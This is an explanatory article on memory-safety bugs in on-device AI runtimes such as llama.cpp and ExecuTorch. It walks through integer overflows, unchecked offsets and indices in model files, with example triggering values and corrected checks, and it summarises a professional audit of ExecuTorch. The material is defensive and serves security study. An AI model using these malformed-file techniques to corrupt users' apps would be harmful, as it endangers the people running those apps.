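# Memory-safety vulnerabilities in deep-learning runtimes on phones and desktop computers

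## How a runtime turns a model file into memory

A deep-learning runtime, also called an inference engine, is a program that loads and runs a trained neural network on a phone or computer. Phone apps use runtimes to fill in missing parts of a photo, answer questions about a text or work out who is speaking in a recording, according to *SoK*, a survey of attacks on phone AI (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). On a desktop computer, a runtime can run a chat model without a remote server. Runtimes include Google's LiteRT (formerly TensorFlow Lite), Meta's ExecuTorch, Microsoft's ONNX Runtime, Apple's Core ML and the open-source llama.cpp, which runs language models in many desktop and phone chat apps.

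These runtimes consist mostly of C and C++ code. A C or C++ program can try to read or write any address, and the language does not check that the address belongs to the intended buffer. A memory-safety vulnerability is a mistake that lets an outsider influence such an access. Runtimes are prone to this because a model file holds not only trained weights but also the counts, shapes and offsets that the runtime uses to work out how much memory to reserve and where to find each piece of data. One wrong number in the file's header can therefore cause an invalid access, even if the trained weights are sound.

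### Tensors and their sizes

A tensor is a multi-dimensional array of numbers. Its shape is the list of its dimensions, and its element type fixes how many bytes each number takes. Google's introduction to LiteRT uses MobileNetV2, a small image classifier, whose input has the shape 1 × 3 × 224 × 224: one image, three colour channels, 224 rows and 224 columns. The element type is float32, a four-byte number, so the arithmetic is short:

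1 × 3 × 224 × 224 = 150,528 elements  
150,528 × 4 bytes = 602,112 bytes

Many language-model files use compressed types, which pack a block of weights with a shared scale. For these types, the size calculation also includes a division.

The shape also determines where each element is stored. In a tensor of shape [4, 3, 2], element [i, j, k] is at position i×3×2 + j×2 + k, according to the schema for LiteRT's files (TensorFlow, 2017). The last element, [3, 2, 1], is therefore at position 23, counting from 0, in a buffer with 24 places. If a runtime treated the same buffer as having shape [4, 3, 3], it would try to access the last element at position 35, beyond the end of the buffer, and nothing in C++ would prevent this.

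An operator is one computation step, such as matrix multiplication or addition, and a kernel is the code that carries it out. A model is a set of tensors and a sequence of operators that compute some of those tensors from others.

### One file, from disk to answer

GGUF, llama.cpp's format, is the easiest to follow because a loader can read it almost in order from the first byte. The project introduced it in August 2023, according to *GGML Universal File (GGUF)*, an entry in PRONOM, the UK National Archives' register of file formats. The GGUF specification is *gguf.md* from ggml, the tensor library underneath llama.cpp.

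A GGUF file starts with a header that contains the four bytes "GGUF", a version number, and two 64-bit counts, one for the tensors and one for the metadata entries. A loader uses the counts to allocate arrays and control its loops.

The metadata comes next. It consists of named values such as the model's architecture, the length of text it can handle and its whole vocabulary. A length precedes each string, and an element type and element count precede each array. Arrays can contain other arrays. Nothing else marks where an entry ends, so a loader that misreads one length starts reading the next entry in the wrong place.

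The tensor list comes next. Each item has a name, the number of dimensions (at most four at present), the dimensions as 64-bit numbers, a code for the element type, and an offset, which is the distance from the start of the data area to the tensor's first byte. No field gives the tensor's length in bytes, so the loader has to compute it from the shape and type, then check whether offset plus length falls inside the file. The specification requires anyone writing a file to keep every tensor's data within the data area, but this gives no protection unless the loader checks it.

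Once the loader has the sizes, it either reserves memory and copies the weights into it, or has the operating system map the file, which makes the file's bytes appear at addresses in the program's memory. The loader also needs working memory for activations, the intermediate results that operators pass to one another.

Next the runtime chooses its backends. A backend, or delegate, is a module that runs operators on particular hardware or through a particular library. According to Google, LiteRT uses a library called XNNPACK for the main processor on every platform. It uses OpenCL, Metal or WebGPU for graphics chips, depending on the system, and modules for various chip makers' neural processors. When a backend lacks an operator, LiteRT automatically falls back to another backend.

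The operators run only after that. PyTorch's *ExecuTorch Runtime Overview* describes this stage in ExecuTorch as a simple loop over an array of instructions, most of them pointers to kernels and delegates.

A chat program can run everything up to that loop before the user types anything. Sen, Longoria and Liu's *LIMA*, a study of 60 disclosed flaws in local language-model software, sorts GGUF's fields by the loading stage that uses them.

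### The other formats

A GGUF file contains no operators, so llama.cpp reads the name of the architecture from the file and builds the sequence of operators from its own source code. The GGUF specification lists a stored computation graph as a future extension. The other main formats store the sequence of operators in the file, so whoever writes the file chooses the operators as well as the data they work on.

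LiteRT's .tflite file is a FlatBuffer, a binary format that a program can read without unpacking it first. In TensorFlow's schema, a tensor has a shape, a type and a buffer index, and an operator has a code and lists of the indices of its input and output tensors. An index of −1 means that an optional input is absent, so a kernel must check for −1 before using the index to look up a tensor. Models above 2 GB store their weights outside the FlatBuffer and use a 64-bit offset and size to locate them.

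ExecuTorch's .pte file is also a FlatBuffer, usually followed by segments of raw data. ExecuTorch's *pte file format* gives the byte layout of an optional extra header, which stores the size of the FlatBuffer part and the position where the segments start. The FlatBuffer part is close to a small program. In Meta's schema, its instructions can call a kernel, call a delegate, move a value, free a tensor's data or jump to another instruction when a condition is false. It also refers to blocks of data for the delegates, on the order of 10 to 100 MB each. Each backend parses its own blocks, so one .pte file can pass through several parsers.

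ONNX is a format that lets a developer train a model in one framework and run it in another. Apple's Core ML, which runs on the company's systems, uses the .mlmodel format. Both formats use Protocol Buffers, a general-purpose encoding that a loader unpacks into objects before use.

The table sets out the fields that matter most for memory in the three formats whose layouts appear above.

| The field controls | GGUF | .tflite | .pte |
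|---|---|---|---|
| Counts | tensors, metadata entries, array elements, dimensions | entries in the lists of tensors, operators and buffers | entries in the lists of values, instructions and segments |
| Lengths | strings | buffers | segments, the program part, working-memory areas |
| Offsets | start of each tensor's data | start of each buffer in files above 2 GB | start of each segment, place of each tensor in working memory |
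| Shapes | 64-bit dimensions | 32-bit dimensions | 32-bit dimensions |
| Indices and codes | element types | buffers, operator codes, inputs and outputs | operators, values, delegates, jump targets |

### Why the code is native and copies so little

Phones have little memory to spare, and the smallest devices that these runtimes support have no operating system. A runtime that needed a Python interpreter would be useless on such devices, and this is one of the objections to vLLM, a popular server engine, that Nachin, Desai and colleagues (2026) raise in *ExecuTorch*. ExecuTorch's core targets C++17 and takes up less than 50 kB without kernels and backends. On a toy model with one multiplication and one addition, Nachin and colleagues counted 9,272 processor cycles for ExecuTorch, including loading, against 654,009 for PyTorch Mobile, the earlier runtime for the same models. The ratio would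 be much smaller for a real network, which spends most of its time inside kernels, but it still shows that the designers wanted the device to do no work that a compiler could have done beforehand.

Mapping the file serves the same purpose. llama.cpp originally read weights into memory in the ordinary way, then changed its file format in 2023 so that it could map them. *Make loading weights 10-100x faster*, llama.cpp's note on the change, explains that mapping avoids a copy of several gigabytes, may allow larger models to fit, and lets several processes share the same pages of memory. Justine (2023), who worked on the change, reported that Meta's LLaMA model loaded 100 times faster in half the memory. Loading is faster partly because the operating system can leave a mapped page on disk until the program first accesses it.

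LiteRT and ExecuTorch also map model data into memory instead of copying it. Google's *TfLiteTensor*, the reference page for LiteRT's tensor structure, lists a read-only mapped memory type and separate fields for a tensor's dimensions and its size in bytes, which have to agree. In ExecuTorch, constant tensors point directly into the data of the .pte file. With mapping, numbers in the file directly determine which addresses kernels will read, but copying is not safer in itself, because a program that copies too much also corrupts memory.

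ExecuTorch plans memory in advance. When a developer exports a model, the compiler uses each tensor's size and lifespan to assign it a place in one of a few fixed areas of memory. By default it reuses the smallest free stretch that fits. The .pte file stores the plan as an area number and a byte offset for each tensor, along with the total size of each area. On the device, the runtime passes an area, offset and size to its allocator to get an address. The call returns an error if it fails, according to PyTorch's reference.

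The plan saves memory by letting two tensors share the same bytes at different times, so the runtime cannot reject a plan as unsafe simply because its tensors overlap. Nachin and colleagues list "shape soundness" among the exporter's guarantees, meaning that the shapes in the graph obey each operator's rules. But this guarantee covers only what the exporter produces, and the device cannot distinguish that from a file somebody has edited by hand.

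Backends also allocate memory of their own. *Streamlining LLM Inference at the Edge with TFLite* (Khan and Chen, 2024) explains that XNNPACK rearranges the weights of its heaviest operators into a layout that suits the processor, which speeds up inference but uses more memory. PyTorch likewise warns that kernels and backends may allocate memory outside ExecuTorch's own manager. A careful loader therefore protects only some of the memory that a runtime uses.

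### Words for what goes wrong

An integer overflow happens when the result of a calculation is too large for its integer type, so the stored value wraps round. An unsigned 32-bit integer can hold values up to 4,294,967,295. Multiplying 65,536 by 65,536 gives one more than that, so the program stores 0.

An out-of-bounds read or write accesses memory outside the buffer the program meant to use. A heap buffer overflow is an access past the end of a buffer in the heap, the region that holds memory a program reserves while running. Integer overflows and heap buffer overflows often occur together. Archibald's *GGML GGUF File Format Vulnerabilities* describes an old version of the GGUF loader that read a string's length from the file and reserved that many bytes plus one. For the largest possible 64-bit length, adding one gives zero, so the loader received a tiny buffer and then copied into it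 using the original length. The developers merged a fix in January 2024.

A use-after-free happens when a program uses an object after releasing its memory, which may already hold something else. For example, ExecuTorch can free a delegate's large data segment once the backend has initialised. If the backend kept a pointer into that segment and used it later, that would be a use-after-free.

These faults can go unnoticed because the stray address often holds something harmless. AddressSanitizer, a compiler tool, exposes them during testing. It adds a check to each memory access, puts forbidden zones around buffers and stops the program at the first violation. It makes programs too slow and too large for ordinary release. If a runtime packs many tensors into one large area, the tool by default treats that area as a single buffer and does not detect an overrun from one tensor into its neighbour.

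The consequences of a memory-safety bug range from a crash to code execution. In a crash, the program stops, and the user loses a conversation or has an app that fails every time it opens the file. In a memory leak, in the security sense, an out-of-bounds read exposes data from elsewhere in the process to someone who should not have it, such as pieces of another document or addresses that make a further attack easier. (Programmers also use "memory leak" for memory that a program forgets to release, which is a resource problem.) In code execution, the attacker uses a stray write to take over what the program does next, and gains access to whatever the app can reach. Demonstrating a crash does not establish that code execution is possible, because the attacker must also get past operating system defenses that place code and data at unpredictable addresses and forbid running data as code.

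Disclosed flaws receive a public identifier, called a CVE, and usually a CVSS score from 0 to 10. The score is based on a few judgements, including whether the attack works over a network, whether a user has to do something, and how badly it harms confidentiality, integrity and availability. OSV's *CVE-2025-53630* (2025) describes another integer overflow in llama.cpp's GGUF parser, since fixed. It gives the flaw a score of 8.9 and classifies it as a network attack with no user interaction, which is hard to reconcile with the fact that somebody normally has to download and open the file. OSV's *CVE-2026-52131* (2026) concerns an assertion in the GGUF reader, a built-in check that stops the program when it fails. Its score of 7.5 is odder, because it is based on a high impact on confidentiality and none on availability.

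### Who supplies the file

Runtimes open model files from several sources, which makes a careless loader a serious problem. It would be only a nuisance if every file came from the runtime's own developers.

Public model hubs are the widest route for malformed files to reach a runtime. Anybody can upload a model to Hugging Face, the largest hub, and Archibald lists its files as one way to reach the GGUF loader. In Sen and colleagues' threat model, an attacker uploads a malformed file, and a user downloads and runs it, believing it is safe. Hubs scan uploads, but mainly for harmful model behaviour and for formats that can run code when opened, so a well-behaved model with a malformed count in its header can pass.

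An app may also fetch models by itself. Google's instructions show LiteRT loading a model from the app's own assets, from any file path and, in the browser version, from a web address. When an app downloads a model after installation, the file's integrity depends on the developer's server, the connection and any check the app makes on arrival. ExecuTorch also lets developers keep the program in a .pte file and the weights in a separate .ptd file. Several models can then share the weights, which may come from a different source than the program.

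Another app on the phone can send a model file through a share menu or leave it in shared storage. Phone operating systems keep apps out of each other's private folders, so the runtime loads the file only if a user opens it or an app reads models from shared storage.

A web page can build a graph without a model file by using WebNN, a browser interface for neural networks. The page's script adds operators one at a time and supplies the tensor shapes.

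Programs such as Ollama and LocalAI wrap an engine in a layer that manages models and answers requests from other software, including requests sent over a network. Anyone who can reach that interface may be able to make the program fetch or load a model. If a laptop accepts only connections from itself, only programs running on it can reach the interface. If the owner has opened the interface to an office network, other devices on that network can reach it too.

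A flaw in the model loader gives an attacker almost nothing extra when the model is bundled in a signed app. Android and iOS check the app's signature when they install it, and the signature covers the model as well as the code. An attacker who changes even one byte of the model has to sign the package again with another key and persuade the victim to install it, and could change the code too. Huang and colleagues discuss attackers who take an app apart, alter the model and reassemble it, but those attackers aim to change the model's predictions. None of the five attack categories in their survey is memory corruption in the runtime. The remaining risk is that a developer bundles a malicious model from a public hub without checking it and signs it along with the rest of the app.

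## How a wrong tensor size becomes memory corruption

Runtimes check many of the numbers in a model file before using them, but some of these checks give the wrong result for extreme values, and some functions omit a check that neighbouring functions include. Six error patterns recur. Most of the examples here come from ExecuTorch because *PyTorch ExecuTorch Security Assessment* (Cygan, Vandevanter and Dahlgren, 2026), a review for the security firm Trail of Bits, shows its faulty code line by line, with corrections. ExecuTorch's developers have since fixed every ExecuTorch flaw that this section describes in detail. A few problems with memory limits remain open, and this section describes them only in outline.

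### A product that wraps

ExecuTorch calculated a tensor's size in bytes as an unsigned 64-bit integer, which can hold values up to 2⁶⁴ − 1. Cygan and colleagues tested it with a tensor of four-byte numbers whose dimensions were 2,097,152, 2,097,152 and 1,048,576, or 2²¹, 2²¹ and 2²⁰:

2²¹ × 2²¹ × 2²⁰ = 2⁶² elements  
2⁶² × 4 bytes = 2⁶⁴ bytes  
2⁶⁴ is one more than the largest possible value, so the program stores 0

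Each dimension fits easily in the .pte format's 32-bit field, and the element count fits in the signed 64-bit integer that ExecuTorch uses for it. Only the last multiplication, by 4, overflows, so a loader that checked each dimension separately would not detect the overflow.

The runtime then asked its allocator for the tensor's place in working memory. The allocator applied this check:

offset + size ≤ length of the memory area

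A size of 0 passes the check at any offset inside the area, so the allocator returned a valid address. But the kernel that filled the tensor looped over the element count, which was still 2⁶², and never used the size in bytes. In the test, the area was 64 bytes long and the tensor started 16 bytes into it, which left room for 12 elements. The kernel wrote the thirteenth past the end and continued until it reached an unmapped address and the program crashed.

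A correct check divides instead of multiplying:

element count ≤ bytes available ÷ element size

Here 48 ÷ 4 is 12, which is less than 2⁶², so the loader rejects the file. The division cannot overflow, because its result is never larger than the number of bytes available. A loader can also multiply with a function that reports overflow. Whenever ExecuTorch loads a program, it now checks that no tensor's size calculation will overflow.

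Multiplying the dimensions together needs the same protection. ExecuTorch's function for counting elements multiplied them without checking for overflow, using an integer that is 32 bits wide on a 32-bit device. On such a device, even a plausible shape can make the size in bytes wrap around. A tensor of 32,768 × 32,768 four-byte numbers needs 2³² bytes (4 GB), which becomes 0 in a 32-bit integer.

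A check after the multiplication comes too late, because the wrapped result looks like an ordinary small number. ExecuTorch's backend for Vulkan, a programming interface for graphics chips, tested the element count before reserving a buffer but after the multiplication, so a count that had wrapped to a small value passed the test.

Other engines have had the same fault. PyTorch's *Catch overflows in calculating storage byte size* describes a bug report about a tensor of shape [2, 4, 536870912, 536870912]. Its 2⁶¹ elements of eight bytes each again total exactly 2⁶⁴ bytes, and PyTorch reserved far too little memory. In several of ONNX Runtime's CPU kernels, the product of batch size, channels, height and width could exceed the range of a signed 64-bit integer. The developers replaced the plain integers with SafeInt, a type that checks for overflow, according to onnxruntime's *Use SafeInt for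 size arithmetic in CPU tensor operators to prevent overflow*.

### A sum that wraps

The allocator's check has a weakness of its own, because adding an offset to a size can also wrap. ExecuTorch used the same expression in its loader for models that are already in memory, where both numbers come from the file. Cygan and colleagues give an example with a file of 65,536 bytes:

offset = 2⁶⁴ − 8,192  
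size = 73,728  
offset + size = 2⁶⁴ + 65,536, which the program stores as 65,536

The sum equals the length of the file, so the check passes. The loader then adds the offset to the address where the file's buffer starts. This addition wraps too, and the resulting pointer is 8,192 bytes before the buffer. The runtime would read whatever is there as part of the model.

The correct form avoids the addition:

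offset ≤ limit, and then size ≤ limit − offset

Once the offset has passed the first test, subtracting it from the limit gives a result between zero and the limit, so no calculation in the check can wrap. In the example, the loader rejects the file at the first test because the offset is far larger than 65,536. Ordinary files are handled as before. An offset of 60,000 leaves 5,536 bytes, so a block of 5,536 bytes passes and a block of 5,537 does not.

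Both tests are necessary, and they must run in that order. With only the subtraction test, 65,536 minus the bad offset would wrap around to 73,728, which equals the size in the example, so the file would pass again.

Three ExecuTorch loaders that read models from disk contained the same faulty sum. Cygan and colleagues rated the flaw high severity in those loaders and low severity in the in-memory loader. They also rated the in-memory version harder to exploit because they assumed that models loaded from memory usually come from a device's firmware or trusted storage, where an attacker has little chance to replace them.

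ExecuTorch's basic allocator already used PyTorch's *safe_numerics.h*, a 90-line header of overflow-checked arithmetic that can prevent such errors. A second allocator, used when an app supplies none for temporary memory, had its own allocation function. It added the requested size, the alignment and the size of a small bookkeeping record without checking for overflow. On a 32-bit device, a large request could make this sum wrap around, and the kernel would receive a much smaller buffer than it had requested.

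Three entries in OSV, a public vulnerability database, describe different effects of integer overflows in ExecuTorch's loading code. *PYSEC-2026-1351* (2026) describes memory regions that were smaller than expected, *PYSEC-2026-332* (2026) describes objects placed outside their allocated memory, and *PYSEC-2026-335* (2026) describes overlapping allocations. Unlike the sharing that ExecuTorch plans in advance, an accidental overlap can involve two allocations that are in use at once, so a write to one changes the other.

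### Two fields that disagree

A file can cause memory corruption without an integer overflow if it specifies the size of the same data in two ways and the runtime doesn't check that they agree. ExecuTorch's "bundled program" format, for example, packs a model together with test data. Each tensor in the bundle has a shape and a block of data. The runtime used the shape to calculate how many bytes to copy and never compared the result with the length of the block.

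Cygan and colleagues describe a tensor with a shape of 10,000 four-byte integers and a data block of only four bytes. The runtime would reserve 40,000 bytes, which is correct for the shape, and then copy 40,000 bytes from the four-byte block. The other 39,996 would come from neighbouring memory and end up in the tensor, where anyone who could see the tensor's contents could read them. The missing check is a simple comparison:

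bytes needed for the shape ≤ bytes in the data block

ExecuTorch's XNNPACK backend had a similar problem with the number of dimensions. Its part of the model file stores a list of dimensions and, in a separate field, the number of dimensions. The backend copied the list into a buffer of the same length but passed the separate number to the XNNPACK library. If that number was larger than the length of the list, XNNPACK read past the end of the buffer. The developers fixed this by passing the list's actual length instead, which made it unnecessary to compare the two values.

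The conflict can also be inside the program. ExecuTorch's CUDA backend, for Nvidia graphics chips, sometimes used a temporary buffer to copy a tensor. It reserved four bytes per element, whatever the element type, but then copied the tensor's full number of bytes. For eight-byte integers, the buffer was half the size of the data. The function had already computed the correct element size and total size, but used neither to reserve the buffer.

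Another ExecuTorch function had a comparison the wrong way round. It was supposed to confirm that a block of constant data was at least as long as the tensor that used it:

faulty check: block length ≤ bytes needed  
correct check: bytes needed ≤ block length

The faulty version accepted every block that was too short and rejected blocks longer than necessary. An ordinary model whose blocks are exactly the right length passes both versions, so running valid models would not reveal the mistake. During testing, AddressSanitizer stopped ExecuTorch as it tried to write 16,777,216 bytes past the end of a 1,896-byte region.

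A loader should compare a tensor's declared size with the length of its data before allocating memory. *Add validation of onnx::TensorProto data size before allocation* (adrianlizarraga, 2026) proposes such a check for ONNX Runtime, including for tensors whose data is stored in a separate file.

### Structure used without verification

The comparisons above assume that the runtime can find the fields to compare. In a FlatBuffer, it finds them by following offsets. The file starts with the offset of its main table, which leads to other tables, lists and strings. A bad offset can make the runtime read outside the buffer before it reads any tensor shapes.

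The FlatBuffers library includes a verifier that checks these offsets against the length of the buffer. ExecuTorch offered two levels of checking, and only the stricter one ran the verifier. The minimal level did not even check that the first offset pointed inside the file. Developers could also leave out the verifier to make an app smaller. If an app without the verifier was set to use the stricter level, the runtime logged a message and loaded the file anyway. Cygan and colleagues crashed ExecuTorch's sample program, which used the minimal level, with a malformed 64-byte file.

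The essential check is short:

first offset lies inside the buffer

ExecuTorch now applies the check at both levels and includes the full verifier by default. Cygan and colleagues consider the check mandatory for memory safety. If the verifier is too slow on a particular device, they recommend writing a smaller check for the first offset.

A .pte file can contain more than one FlatBuffer. XNNPACK's part of the model is a FlatBuffer with its own schema, stored as a block of data inside the larger file. ExecuTorch's XNNPACK backend previously did not verify this block. It also read offsets from a small header in front of the block and used them without checking that they stayed inside the block. Verifying the outer file catches neither problem, because the outer schema defines the block only as a series of bytes. The backend now verifies the inner FlatBuffer and checks the header's offsets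 with arithmetic that cannot wrap.

Where verification runs, it checks that a list lies inside the file, but not that the numbers in the list make sense. The three dimensions that multiply to 2⁶² would pass, and so would a dimension count that does not match its list. It also does not check numbers that the runtime later uses as positions in other lists.

The FlatBuffers library checks that a position is within a list before reading from it, but only in debug builds. Release builds omit the check to save time. A developer who tries a malformed file in a debug build may therefore see the program stop at the check, while the release build on users' phones reads past the end of the list.

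### Indices taken on trust

ExecuTorch keeps a model's tensors, numbers and lists in an array of values. Its instructions refer to these values by index, and the indices come from the .pte file. The runtime checked the index in a conditional jump when it loaded the program. For an instruction that moves a value, it used a function that checked the index on every call. It made neither check for an instruction that frees a tensor's data.

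A free instruction with an index beyond the end of the array made the runtime treat whatever lay there as a value. If the bytes happened to carry the marker for a tensor, the runtime would follow a pointer among them and write a zero near the address it found. According to Cygan and colleagues, an attacker could not choose what to write, only try to influence where the zero went. A single zero can still do damage, for instance by turning off a setting that the program tests later. The correct check needs a lower bound as well as an upper one, because the index is a signed number:

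0 ≤ index < number of values

ExecuTorch now applies this check to free instructions when it loads the program. Checking at load time adds little work because it happens only once, but a later instruction can make the result out of date. For example, ExecuTorch checked at load time that every item in a list of tensors was a tensor, and kept pointers to where those tensors were stored. A move instruction could then put a different kind of value in one of those places. During its final clean-up, the runtime followed the old pointers, found the wrong kind of value and aborted. The developers changed the clean-up code so that it no longer follows these pointers.

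A list of indices can be invalid even when every index is in range. A .pte file lists the order in which a tensor's dimensions are laid out in memory, and for a three-dimensional tensor the list should contain 0, 1 and 2 in some order. ExecuTorch checked only that each number was less than 3, so it accepted [0, 0, 0]. It then calculated the stride, the distance in memory from one element to the next along a dimension, only for dimension 0. The strides for the other two dimensions were never set, so they contained whatever was already in that memory, and a kernel that used them could read or write almost anywhere. The loader now rejects repeated numbers.

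A checked lookup can still crash an app, though a crash is less dangerous than memory corruption. The XNNPACK backend looked up tensor identifiers with a standard C++ function that throws an exception if an identifier does not exist. All 74 lookups were inside functions marked as never letting an exception escape. C++ stops the program if an exception does escape such a function, so a file with one invalid identifier could crash an app, but it could not make the lookup read outside the table.

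### Too much memory or too much time

An attacker can crash an app without corrupting its memory. ExecuTorch reads the size of its working memory from the model file, and for a time it accepted negative sizes. Converting a negative number to an unsigned type produces a very large number, so −1 becomes 2⁶⁴ − 1 in a 64-bit type. ExecuTorch now rejects negative sizes but still has no upper limit, so a model file that requests too much memory can crash the app.

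A runtime should compare every requested size with a maximum before reserving memory. Choosing the maximum is harder than writing the check, because a language model may legitimately need several gigabytes, and a limit that suits a desktop computer is too high for a cheap phone. ExecuTorch's developers now require the number of external inputs and outputs in an XNNPACK graph to be below 4,096. They have not agreed on a limit for tensor dimensions in the same backend because they could not tell what would be reasonable.

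Excessive memory requests also hinder testing. If a malformed file makes the program fail while reserving memory, a fuzzer never reaches the code that runs afterwards and misses any bugs there.

ExecuTorch also used to let a conditional jump in a program point to itself. If the condition stayed false, the program would loop forever, hanging the app and draining the phone's battery. The runtime now counts the instructions it executes and returns an error at a fixed maximum. This is simpler than working out in advance whether a program will finish, but the maximum has to be high enough for genuine models.

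Another loop in the XNNPACK backend had a bug that any model, malicious or not, could trigger if it used the backend to output eight-byte integers. The loop was meant to count down through a tensor's elements and stop when the counter fell below zero. But the counter was unsigned, so after 0 it wrapped around to the largest possible value and the loop continued with an invalid index. The developers fixed the bug by making the counter signed.

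### From an invalid write to code execution

For each pattern, the table compares the worst result that Cygan and colleagues consider possible with what they report from their own tests of ExecuTorch.

| Pattern | Most an attacker could gain | Reported test result |
|---|---|---|
| Product wraps | write past a buffer, possibly code execution | out-of-bounds writes, then a crash |
| Sum wraps | exposure of nearby memory; in an allocator, a write past a buffer | none |
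| Fields disagree | exposure of nearby memory; with a faulty length check, a write past a buffer and possibly code execution | out-of-bounds reads and writes, which AddressSanitizer stopped |
| Structure not verified | exposure of nearby memory, or use of a different model from the one in the file | crashes on invalid reads |
| Index not checked | a zero written to a location the attacker can influence; in the XNNPACK backend, possibly code execution | a crash on an invalid read |
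| No limit on memory or time | a crash, a hang or a drained battery | failed allocations and endless loops |

None of these tests took control of the program, which requires more than corrupting memory. In the wrapped-product case, a loop over 2⁶² elements runs out of valid memory and crashes long before it finishes. An attacker would gain more than a crash only if the program used some of the overwritten data first. An overrun that stops by itself is more worrying because the program keeps running with damaged data. The undersized CUDA buffer would have caused this kind of overrun, with a copy exactly twice as long as the buffer.

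To take control of the program, an attacker usually also has to change a pointer that the program will later use to find code or data. Overwriting part of a picture or a tensor may only make the model's output wrong. Cygan and colleagues mention function pointers and the allocator's own records as possible targets for an attack that uses the wrapped product, but they did not demonstrate one.

Address randomization, in which the operating system places a program's memory at unpredictable addresses, makes a changed pointer harder to exploit because the attacker doesn't know what address to write. This particularly hinders an attacker who uploads a model to a public hub, because they must finish the file before the victim's phone or computer assigns those addresses.

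An out-of-bounds read can weaken this protection by revealing an address, but the attacker also has to receive that address. In the bundled-program example, the exposed bytes end up in a tensor on the user's device. They reach a remote attacker only if the app sends its results elsewhere, such as to a server or a shared document.

Allocator hardening makes it hard to predict what lies next to a buffer. A hardened allocator may vary the positions of objects, keep objects of different sizes apart, check its records for damage or put inaccessible pages around large blocks. An overrun may then reach data that is useless to an attacker or stop the program at once. The free-instruction flaw depends on what happens to follow the array, because the runtime writes only if those bytes look like a tensor.

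Hardening only protects allocations from one another, so it misses a write that runs from one tensor into the next inside ExecuTorch's working memory. AddressSanitizer also misses such a write by default. The damage is limited as long as the write stays within that memory, because it mostly overwrites tensor data rather than pointers.

These protections make an attack less reliable but don't fix the bug, and they vary between devices. The smallest devices ExecuTorch supports have no operating system to randomize addresses. Developers therefore have good reason to fix an invalid write even if nobody has turned it into an attack.

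Advisories often blur the difference between possible and confirmed code execution. In OSV's entry on undersized memory regions in ExecuTorch, the summary reads "leads to code execution", while the full description reads "potentially resulting in code execution". The description fits the available evidence better, because the field for known exploits in the entry's severity score is set to "unreported".

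## What a professional audit of ExecuTorch found

Trail of Bits found most of the faulty code described in the previous section during its review in early 2026. The Open Source Technology Improvement Fund (OSTIF) arranged the review with support from Alpha-Omega, which funds open-source security. The review's budget, methods and gaps are on record, so readers can judge how far its results apply.

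### How the auditors worked

Three consultants spent nine engineer-weeks on the review between 12 January and 11 February 2026. They had the full source code and documentation. They mainly examined whether a malicious or malformed .pte file could break the runtime's memory safety. They also looked at audio files, bundled test data and the Python developer tools.

The codebase was too large to read in full, so the consultants searched it by hand for dangerous patterns. They traced numbers from the .pte file through the runtime to the places where those numbers affect memory. They also used static analysis, which examines source code without running it. Their tools were the Clang compiler with extra warnings switched on and the analysis programs Cppcheck, CodeQL and Semgrep.

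The consultants fuzzed ExecuTorch with libFuzzer, which alters input files at random and keeps the alterations that reach new code. Their test program loaded each altered .pte file and ran the model if it loaded, while AddressSanitizer checked for invalid memory accesses. A language model wrote the first version of this test program. It also wrote the dictionary, a list of byte strings, such as operator names, that the fuzzer can insert into files. The consultants reproduced every crash on a clean build of ExecuTorch, so mistakes in the test program are unlikely to explain the findings.

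The audit report rates each finding for severity and difficulty of exploitation. High severity means that a flaw could affect many users, with serious reputational, legal or financial consequences. The report rates 31 of the findings as medium difficulty, which means that an attacker would have to write an exploit or know the system in depth.

### The 42 findings

Cygan and colleagues reported 42 findings: eight of high severity, 14 medium, 19 low and one undetermined. They classed 32 as data validation, six as undefined behaviour (operations whose result C++ does not define) and four as denial of service. Counting only the 32 slightly understates the role of malformed files, because they classed the tensor size that wrapped to zero as undefined behaviour.

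The table classifies each finding by the first file the report lists for it. The extensions, which are optional code around the core, load files and prepare inputs.

| Part of ExecuTorch | High | Medium | Low | Undetermined | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core runtime | 5 | 6 | 8 | 0 | 19 |
| XNNPACK backend | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| Extensions | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| Developer tools | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
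| CUDA backend | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Vulkan backend | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Cadence backend | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Several parts | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Going by their descriptions, about 25 of the findings involve reading or writing outside a buffer. Most of the others can only crash or hang an app.

One of the eight high-severity findings is in the developer tools. Developers use ETRecord files to debug models, and the Python code that opened these files accepted pickle, a Python format that can run code when a program loads it. Cygan and colleagues made a file that ran commands on the computer that opened it. This is the only finding for which they demonstrated code execution, and it threatens a developer's workstation, not the runtime on a user's device. The other seven high-severity findings are in native code.

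Two low-severity findings in the extensions did not require a malicious model. In the first, ExecuTorch's audio loader used the length stated in a WAV file without checking it against the file's actual size. In a test, a 48-byte file that declared 1 MB of audio made the loader read far past the end of its buffer. ExecuTorch's example apps for the speech models Whisper, Parakeet and Voxtral used this loader. People probably open recordings from strangers more readily than model files, so this flaw may have deserved a higher rating. In the second finding, a function copied an entire input file into a variable of at most eight bytes.

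The Cadence flaw occurred without an attacker. Whenever a model used that backend for a batch of matrix multiplications, the code wrote one number just past the end of a temporary buffer. It also failed to fill the buffer with zeros, so the model could give wrong results without any warning.

The 42 findings differ in how many mistakes each covers. One covers all 74 unsafe lookups in the XNNPACK backend, while another concerns a single function that did not check for a missing name.

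### Which method found what

Cygan and colleagues credit fuzzing with 23 findings, of which two are high severity, seven medium and 14 low. Another finding covers the compiler warnings. The remaining 18 include six of the eight high-severity findings. Manual review probably produced most of the 18, and Semgrep then found further instances of three of them.

Nine findings have "integer overflow" in their titles, and fuzzing found none of them, partly because the test program never ran some of the affected code. It loaded models from memory, so it never ran the three disk loaders with the faulty sum. It supplied its own temporary memory, so it never used the second allocator. It included only the XNNPACK backend, so it could not reach the overflows in the Vulkan and CUDA backends.

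The fuzzer could have reached most of the other overflows, but they require very large numbers in particular fields, and the largest number in its dictionary was 4,096. The consultants also only occasionally ran UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer, which reports some integer overflows as they happen.

Off-the-shelf static analysis tools found little. The standard Semgrep rules detected only the pickle problem, which the consultants had already reported. CodeQL found one bug, in which the code multiplied by a structure's size twice and got an offset of 160,000 bytes instead of 400. Cppcheck reported possible memory errors in third-party libraries but no security problems in ExecuTorch's own code.

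Rules written for ExecuTorch did much better. The consultants turned mistakes they had already found into five Semgrep rules and searched the codebase for similar code. Three of the rules found 26 more variants:

- 12 checks with sums that could overflow
- 4 unchecked multiplications by an element size
- 10 unchecked sums or products over a list of numbers

The rules for endless loops and for wrongly initialised pointers found nothing new.

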